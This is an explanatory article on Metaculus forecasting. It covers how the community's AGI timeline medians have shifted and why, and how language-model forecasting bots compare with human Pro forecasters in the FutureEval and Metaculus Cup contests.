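The 2022 and 2023 figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which was published soon after GPT-4's release and compared the forecasts with those of a year before. The later figures come from Metaculus. Of the early 2025 figures, the median for the weak question may be from December 2024, and the median for the strict question is from February 2025.

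By spring 2023 the weak median was about 24 years earlier than in 2020, and the strict median was almost 40 years earlier. Most of the change on both questions came in the last year of that period. Over more than a year, the weak median then gradually moved from December 2026 to June 2028, before moving earlier by almost ten months. The strict median moved later by three years during 2025 and earlier by more than two years during 2026.

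The median forecast can also change quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* lists the strict median as April 2033 on 26 February 2026, and by 15 March it was September 2032.

### News, newcomers and the calendar

The Decoder attributed the big drop of 2022 and 2023 mainly to advances in language models, which is surely right. Forecasters also watch events outside AI labs. Metaculus lets forecasters list factors that could change a forecast and vote on them. In March 2026, the factors with the most votes on the strict question were a Chinese war with Taiwan and strong American regulation of AI companies.

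A change in who is forecasting can move the forecast, just as news can. The weak question had 747 forecasters in spring 2023 and about 1,800 by the latest count. If all 1,800 forecasts are still active, the recency weights make the newest 57 count for more than all the others combined, and the newest 100 have about 71% of the weight. Some of the drop in 2026 could therefore come from a fairly small group of newcomers.

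The third influence is time. If an event hasn't happened by a certain date, forecasters have to move the probability they had placed before that date to later dates, which makes the median later even if they have learned nothing else.

The weak question shows how large this effect can be. In early 2025 its lower quartile was 10 September 2025, so forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before then. Once that day had passed, only 75% of the original probability was left. Half of 75% is 37.5%, so the new median is the date at which the old running total reached 25% + 37.5%, or 62.5%. That date falls between the old median, 11 December 2026, and the old upper quartile, 5 October 2029. It would be in early May 2028 if the probability was spread evenly between those two dates, but more of it was probably near the beginning, which would put the new median closer to the end of 2027.

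In late October 2025 the median forecast was 17 October 2027, ten months later than the median in early 2025. The passage of time alone would have delayed the date at least as much, so the change is not evidence that forecasters had become more sceptical about AI.

The passage of time probably explains only part of the delay in the strict question's median, which moved from April 2030 to June 2033 in 2025. The lower quartile was October 2026, so less than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had passed. The rest of the delay must come from forecasters changing their minds or from changes in who was forecasting.

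Probability stays on dates that have passed until people update their forecasts. In a related question, Metaculus asks when a country will launch a project to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. In the latest figures, the lower quartile was 10 July 2026, which was at least two weeks in the past, so over a quarter of the combined probability was on dates that had passed with no recorded launch. Automatic withdrawal does little to fix this on the weak question, which is due to stay open for 180 years. By default, a forecast is withdrawn after a tenth of that time, or 18 years, so one made in 2020 would stand until 2038.

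### Whether the date is about AGI

Critics find the criteria too easy in some ways and too hard in others. A company could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and one video game. The result would still be a single system and might satisfy the weak question without being any more general than before. Even the strict question may be too easy. In a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator deciding that the first system to satisfy the strict question doesn't deserve the name AGI.

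The robotics condition has the opposite effect, because an AI that could do all office work but couldn't assemble a model car would transform the economy without resolving the strict question.

The main defence of narrow definitions is that nobody can score a forecast without one. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anybody will grade that prediction a year later.

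Other precise definitions can be closer to what people care about. Lee contrasts Benaich's prediction with a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and experienced forecasters, which uses a definition based on work. To meet it, AI must outperform the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The panel's median forecast, published in June 2026, was 2050. That month, the Metaculus median was June 2028 on the weak question and February 2033 on the strict one.

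The definition probably explains a lot of the gap, because passing a few set tests once is much easier than beating specialists at most of their work at a reasonable price. It can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups contain different people.

Some Metaculus forecasters may also answer the title instead of the criteria. The strict question used to be called "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", which encouraged people to give their general view of AGI. The scoring rule rewards forecasters who read the criteria, but only slightly on a question that runs this long. If the weak question resolves in September 2027, averaging in zeros from then until 2200 will reduce even the best possible Baseline score from 183 to about 8.

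One trader on another site, Manifold, read the criteria closely enough to bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. Metaculus publishes nothing that would show how many of its own forecasters read the criteria that closely. The median on its weak AGI question likely mixes two kinds of forecast. Forecasters who follow the text are largely predicting when somebody will test a model on an Atari game, while those who follow the title are predicting something vaguer and more important.

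### One date for a wide range

Metaculus displays the median most prominently, and outsiders usually quote only that. On the strict question, the latest median was November 2030, but the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Someone planning a safety programme may care more about the early quartile, March 2028, than about the median, because the forecast implies at least a one-in-four chance that a programme not ready by then will be too late.

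On the weak question, a mean would depend heavily on the most distant dates. In July 2025 the Community Prediction gave a 1.5% chance to dates after 2200, according to Metaculus. Even placing all of that probability in 2200 would make the mean more than two and a half years later, and placing it in 3000 would make the mean nearly fifteen years later. Forecasters have no reason to think carefully about where after 2200 the probability belongs, because it doesn't affect their scores.

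Adding a median from one Metaculus question to a median from another is unreliable, because medians of different distributions don't generally add up. One question is about how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median in the latest figures was 28.1 months. Adding this to the weak question's median gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for the supposedly less capable system in the strict question. Only 357 people had answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,900 on the strict question. The order could still be right, since a superintelligent AI with no robotic skills could arrive before a machine that builds model cars, as the strict question requires.

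### Forecasts without a track record

Nobody has been scored on a forecast of when general AI will arrive. Forecasters with a good record on elections or on next year's benchmarks may not do as well on an event that has no precedent and could be decades away.

The closest available evidence is mixed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. If Metaculus forecasters also underestimate progress, their dates for general AI are too late.

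The weak question's own history seems to point the other way. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The question was still open after that date and after the January 2026 date that The Decoder had reported. A median should be too early about half the time, so one miss is weak evidence of bias. And if the only obstacle was that nobody had tested a strong model on Montezuma's Revenge, forecasters may have judged AI progress well but overestimated interest in running that test.

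The individual conditions can be checked before either question resolves. For example, a forecaster who expected language models to pass the SAT condition by 2023 was right. But forecasters don't get a separate score for each condition, and the hardest one determines when each question resolves.

### How others quote the dates

A sentence or two is enough to cite these forecasts carefully. One overview of AI timelines reported that, as of December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. It added that the definition had four conditions and was too strict because of its robotics requirement. These details show readers how uncertain the forecast is and why its date might be later than the one they care about.

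The Decoder's article also describes the main conditions and distinguishes the weak question from the strict one. But the headline, which is all that many people will have seen, says that Metaculus "predicts human-like AI by 2026". This drops the word "weak" and turns a roughly even chance into a prediction.

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) is much less careful. It gives the SAT condition as about 75% accuracy, but the question requires a score at the 75th percentile of students. It suggests that the remaining game is one "such as Breakout or Space Invaders", both of which DeepMind's programs had mastered by 2015, and doesn't mention Montezuma's Revenge. It also repeats Mollick's remark that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. That can be true only if the comparison is with forecasts from the last months before ChatGPT's release in November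 2022, because the median in spring 2022 was still October 2042.

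## Forecasting bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has run contests for bots since 2024. A bot researches each question and submits a forecast without human help, usually using a large language model. In 2025, a team of the ten best bots clearly lost to ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters. In two rounds in 2026, the teams finished so close that luck could explain the difference.

### The FutureEval programme

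The programme began in the third quarter of 2024 as the AI Forecasting Benchmark, and Metaculus renamed it FutureEval in February 2026. Its main event is a tournament with $50,000 in prizes, which Metaculus holds three times a year. Including the MiniBench contests, which run every two weeks, the programme offers about $175,000 a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

Metaculus also ranks AI models that nobody has adapted for forecasting. It gives each model the same prompt on most of the site's open questions and updates a leaderboard as those questions resolve. The Community Prediction and the Pro Forecasters appear on the leaderboard for comparison.

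Metaculus doesn't name a funder in its description of the programme. Open Philanthropy awarded $532,400 for comparing language models with human forecasters, which presumably paid for part of the programme. The makers of two leading bots got their models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. In autumn 2025 the 15 best prize winners spent about $1.40 per question, so a season of 400 questions would cost about $560.

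Testing bots on past questions is faster than running a contest about future events, but it is unreliable because a model may have learned the answer in training, or its search may return an article published after the event. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) discusses a paper in which a language model narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 against 0.095, but the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions.

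### Ten bots against ten Pros

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison of bots and Pros. Between January and April, bots forecast on 327 questions about events in the following weeks or months. Metaculus randomly selected 100 of these for the Pros to forecast too. After annulments and one unclear outcome, the comparison included 99 shared questions.

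The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots had only the last 90 minutes. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. The Pros could read each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, while each bot worked alone. Metaculus scored the forecasts standing when each question closed, using spot Peer scores and a head-to-head score.

Metaculus ranked the bots by their total score on the questions the Pros weren't given, and took the top ten. Choosing the ten bots that did best on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. Some of the questions used for the ranking had reduced weights because their outcomes were related, but Metaculus checked that the same ten bots would have qualified without the weights. All the shared questions counted equally.

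Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts in the same way as the Community Prediction, but without the recency weights. The head-to-head score compares the two combined forecasts:

Head-to-head = 100 × ln(b / h)

Here b is the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome, and h is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. If the bot team gives an event a 60% chance and the Pro team gives it 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

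Metaculus has made this comparison in six seasons. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data. The last column shows what each average score would mean if the Pros had given the correct answer a 70% probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability if the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
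| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935, from which the interval beside the score is derived. If the teams were exactly equal in skill, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal.

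The data rule out a gap as large as the one in Q2 2025, but they fit a true lead of six or seven points for the Pros almost as well as a true lead of six for the bots. If questions vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,700 shared questions for an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 1.25 points, which would take more than five years at 100 questions a season. The change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

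The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance on every question. The two teams' average scores were still close because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

### Individual bots and very large teams

The best humans have kept a clearer lead over bots in individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Individual ranks depend more on luck, because with so many entrants someone is likely to do unusually well or badly.

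In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The teams did better probably because combining forecasts cancels more errors among bots than among Pros. The Pros had already seen each other's forecasts and arguments, so they had fewer separate errors to cancel.

Adding more bots eventually makes the combined forecast worse, because many mediocre forecasts worsen even a median. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in summer, about as badly as the ten best bots had done in 2024. In spring, more than 60 of the entrants were Metaculus's own test bots, some of which ran weak models.

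The type of question may matter too. In spring the bot team beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric questions, but lost by 2.5 on binary questions and 5.0 on multiple choice. There were only 27 numeric and 9 multiple choice questions, so these differences could easily be luck.

Numeric questions also gave bots an unfair advantage. If the answer had to be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivered in a month, a bot could put a narrow spike of probability on every whole number and nothing in between. This raised its score without improving the forecast, and a person entering a forecast with a mouse could hardly do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to the discrete type.

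### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for people. Bots can enter but can't win its prizes. In spring 2026, humans took first and second place and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

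By 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 more than the best human. Shortly before the season ended, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander bases the claim that AI has caught up with top humans partly on a September 2026 *Economist* report about the Cup.

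A bot can lead the Cup even if a team of Pros would beat it. The Cup ranks individuals, so the luckiest of many good bots only has to finish ahead of each human. Luck also affects the rankings because the Cup has only about 50 questions. Just two of the ten leading humans in spring were in the top ten again in July, and the bot Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th place. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition rather than a strict head-to-head contest.

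Bots can also answer every question and keep their forecasts current more easily than people can. The Cup rewards both, as do other Metaculus tournaments for people. In spring, only 54 of the 1,130 human entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd in the whole field, in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters, which is below the middle. This advantage matters little in the main FutureEval tournament, where each question closes after 90 minutes and the Pros answer nearly all of theirs.

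The third difference is that bots in the Cup can copy the Community Prediction, which entrants can see once the hidden period ends. The Community Prediction averages a Peer score of 14.8 across the site and has ranked among the top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016, so a bot that starts from it has a large advantage over most people. But the leading bots clearly do their own research too. De Neufville says Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

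Copying is also central to a dispute about ForecastBench, a separate test that includes questions from prediction markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* said the best systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that nobody had checked whether these systems were forecasting independently or just combining market prices. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but *The copier line* supports part of its complaint. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had seen, and none was demonstrably better.

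Bots have had their clearest success against humans in finance. Preseen's bot took first place in one of Metaculus's Market Pulse tournaments, which cover financial questions and allow bots to win prizes. This fits the numeric results in spring. Financial questions have plenty of data, and a bot can update its forecasts as often as the numbers change.

### What separates good bots from poor ones

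For the first year, the choice of language model mattered most to a bot's performance. Metaculus enters simple bots that search for news, give a model the results and a prompt of about 30 lines, run it five times and combine the answers. The model has to state how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each answer could come about. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots, using OpenAI's o1 model, won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025.

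Other bot makers then switched to the best models, and scaffolding, the software around the model, became more important. Scaffolding can divide a question into parts, search repeatedly, check the reasoning and combine many forecasts. In autumn 2025 the five best bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot with a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question. By spring 2026 Metaculus's best simple bot had fallen to 18th out of 173.

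A better model still helps. In spring, Metaculus tested eight models with normal and extra reasoning, and all eight scored higher with extra reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. No search service was clearly better than the others, but bots that used several sources tended to do well.

In autumn 2025, 39 bot makers answered a survey about their methods. These are some of the differences between those who did well and those who didn't:

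| | Prize winners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Different research sources | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Requests to a language model per question | 28 | 7 |
| Looked up similar questions that had already resolved | 34% | 0% |
| | **Top 15 winners** | **Lower half of winners** |
| Carefully calculated how often such events happen | 40% | 7% |
| Set limits on extreme forecasts | 47% | 29% |
| Spending per question | $1.40 | $0.50 |

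A survey can't show which of these habits caused the better scores. Metaculus tested 33 features in its spring 2026 survey, and none had a clear link with success after it corrected for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest link.

The evidence for correcting a bot's probabilities afterwards is better. Platt scaling adjusts each forecast with a formula fitted to earlier errors, so that events a bot rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. On binary questions it improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016.

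Limits on extreme forecasts probably help because bots sometimes misread a question completely. Several makers saw their bots mistake an open question for one that had already resolved and enter a near-certain answer. One leading bot lost 80 points on one question because it confused the units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring, and the development time makers reported had almost no relation to their scores in autumn.

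Metaculus also tried to improve a prompt automatically by rewarding forecasts close to the Community Prediction. In the autumn tournament, the new prompt averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary one. Metaculus has several untested explanations for the lower score, including that some of the Community Predictions were out of date. Human crowd forecasts may also be becoming less useful for improving bots, now that the best bots are about as accurate.

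### How long simple bots will stay behind

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In May 2026, the best simple bot on its leaderboard was about 16 points behind the Pros, and new models were raising scores by about 0.9 points a month. If that trend continued, simple bots would overtake the Pros in June 2027.

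By November, Alexander thought ordinary models were only six months behind the specialised bots and expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026. The two estimated dates are six months apart, but extending a straight line through results from a few models gives only a rough estimate, and matching the best individuals is easier than beating a team of them.

Bots may also stop improving once they reach the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects us to find out whether they will within a year or two. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because chance causes most of the remaining error. The 2026 results so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit if bots were improving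 steadily and only now passing the human level.

### Should bots count towards the Community Prediction?

Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default because they update so often, but it could instead limit how often a bot's update counts as new. Choosing which bots to admit would be harder. The summer results suggest that including all the bots would make the forecast worse, though including a few of the best might improve it.

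The best bots are not fully independent of one another because many use the same models. Among the ten highest-scoring bot makers outside Metaculus who answered the spring survey, all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 gets a question wrong, all nine bots may too. Some makers add another company's model to reduce this risk. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring, included xAI's Grok because its errors were less like those of the other models.

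Keeping bots out of the Community Prediction also lets Metaculus use it to measure how AI compares with an ordinary crowd of human forecasters. If Metaculus displayed a combined forecast from the best bots beside it, readers could use both and see where they disagree.

De Neufville says that top human forecasters also use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Metaculus says the same of its Pros, so FutureEval compares people who can use AI with bots that work alone. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%.

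Nobody outside Metaculus can tell how much of a given Community Prediction comes from AI, because people can enter a chatbot's answer as their own. Metaculus also lets people use AI openly. In the 2026 ACX contest, for example, entrants could run a bot account alongside their own, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. But a person who wants a medal or a place among the Pros has a reason to enter the bot's forecasts on their personal account instead.

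### What human forecasters still add

Employers and readers can learn less about someone's judgment from a track record if a bot may have done the work. Prize money has also shifted towards bots. The Metaculus Cup that opened in August 2026 has a prize pool of $5,000, a tenth of what bot makers compete for each season. Metaculus will add $2,500 if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, so it is still trying to draw interest to the human crowd.

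Bots don't have to be more accurate than people to replace them on ordinary short questions, because they can be faster and cheaper. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The similarity of the three forecasts is reassuring, though they could all be wrong. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

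People are harder to replace on questions unlike those in the contests. All the shared questions in FutureEval resolve within months, and many have a clear history to learn from. Good Judgment argues that its clients instead ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data. Alexander adds that bots still need to be tested on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

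Alexander ran into this limit when the two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, verified by monitoring data centres. Alexander supports such a treaty and didn't accept the numbers, arguing that the question was too unusual for the bots' record to apply. Alexander also noted that AI specialists have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters in the past, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the bots' forecasts the first time they contradicted a belief that mattered.

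Human forecasters also do work that the scores don't measure, such as proposing questions, noticing loopholes in the wording and explaining their reasoning to people who disagree. Bot makers report that unusual resolution criteria cause some of their bots' worst failures, so a comment from a careful reader can help a bot more than another news search.
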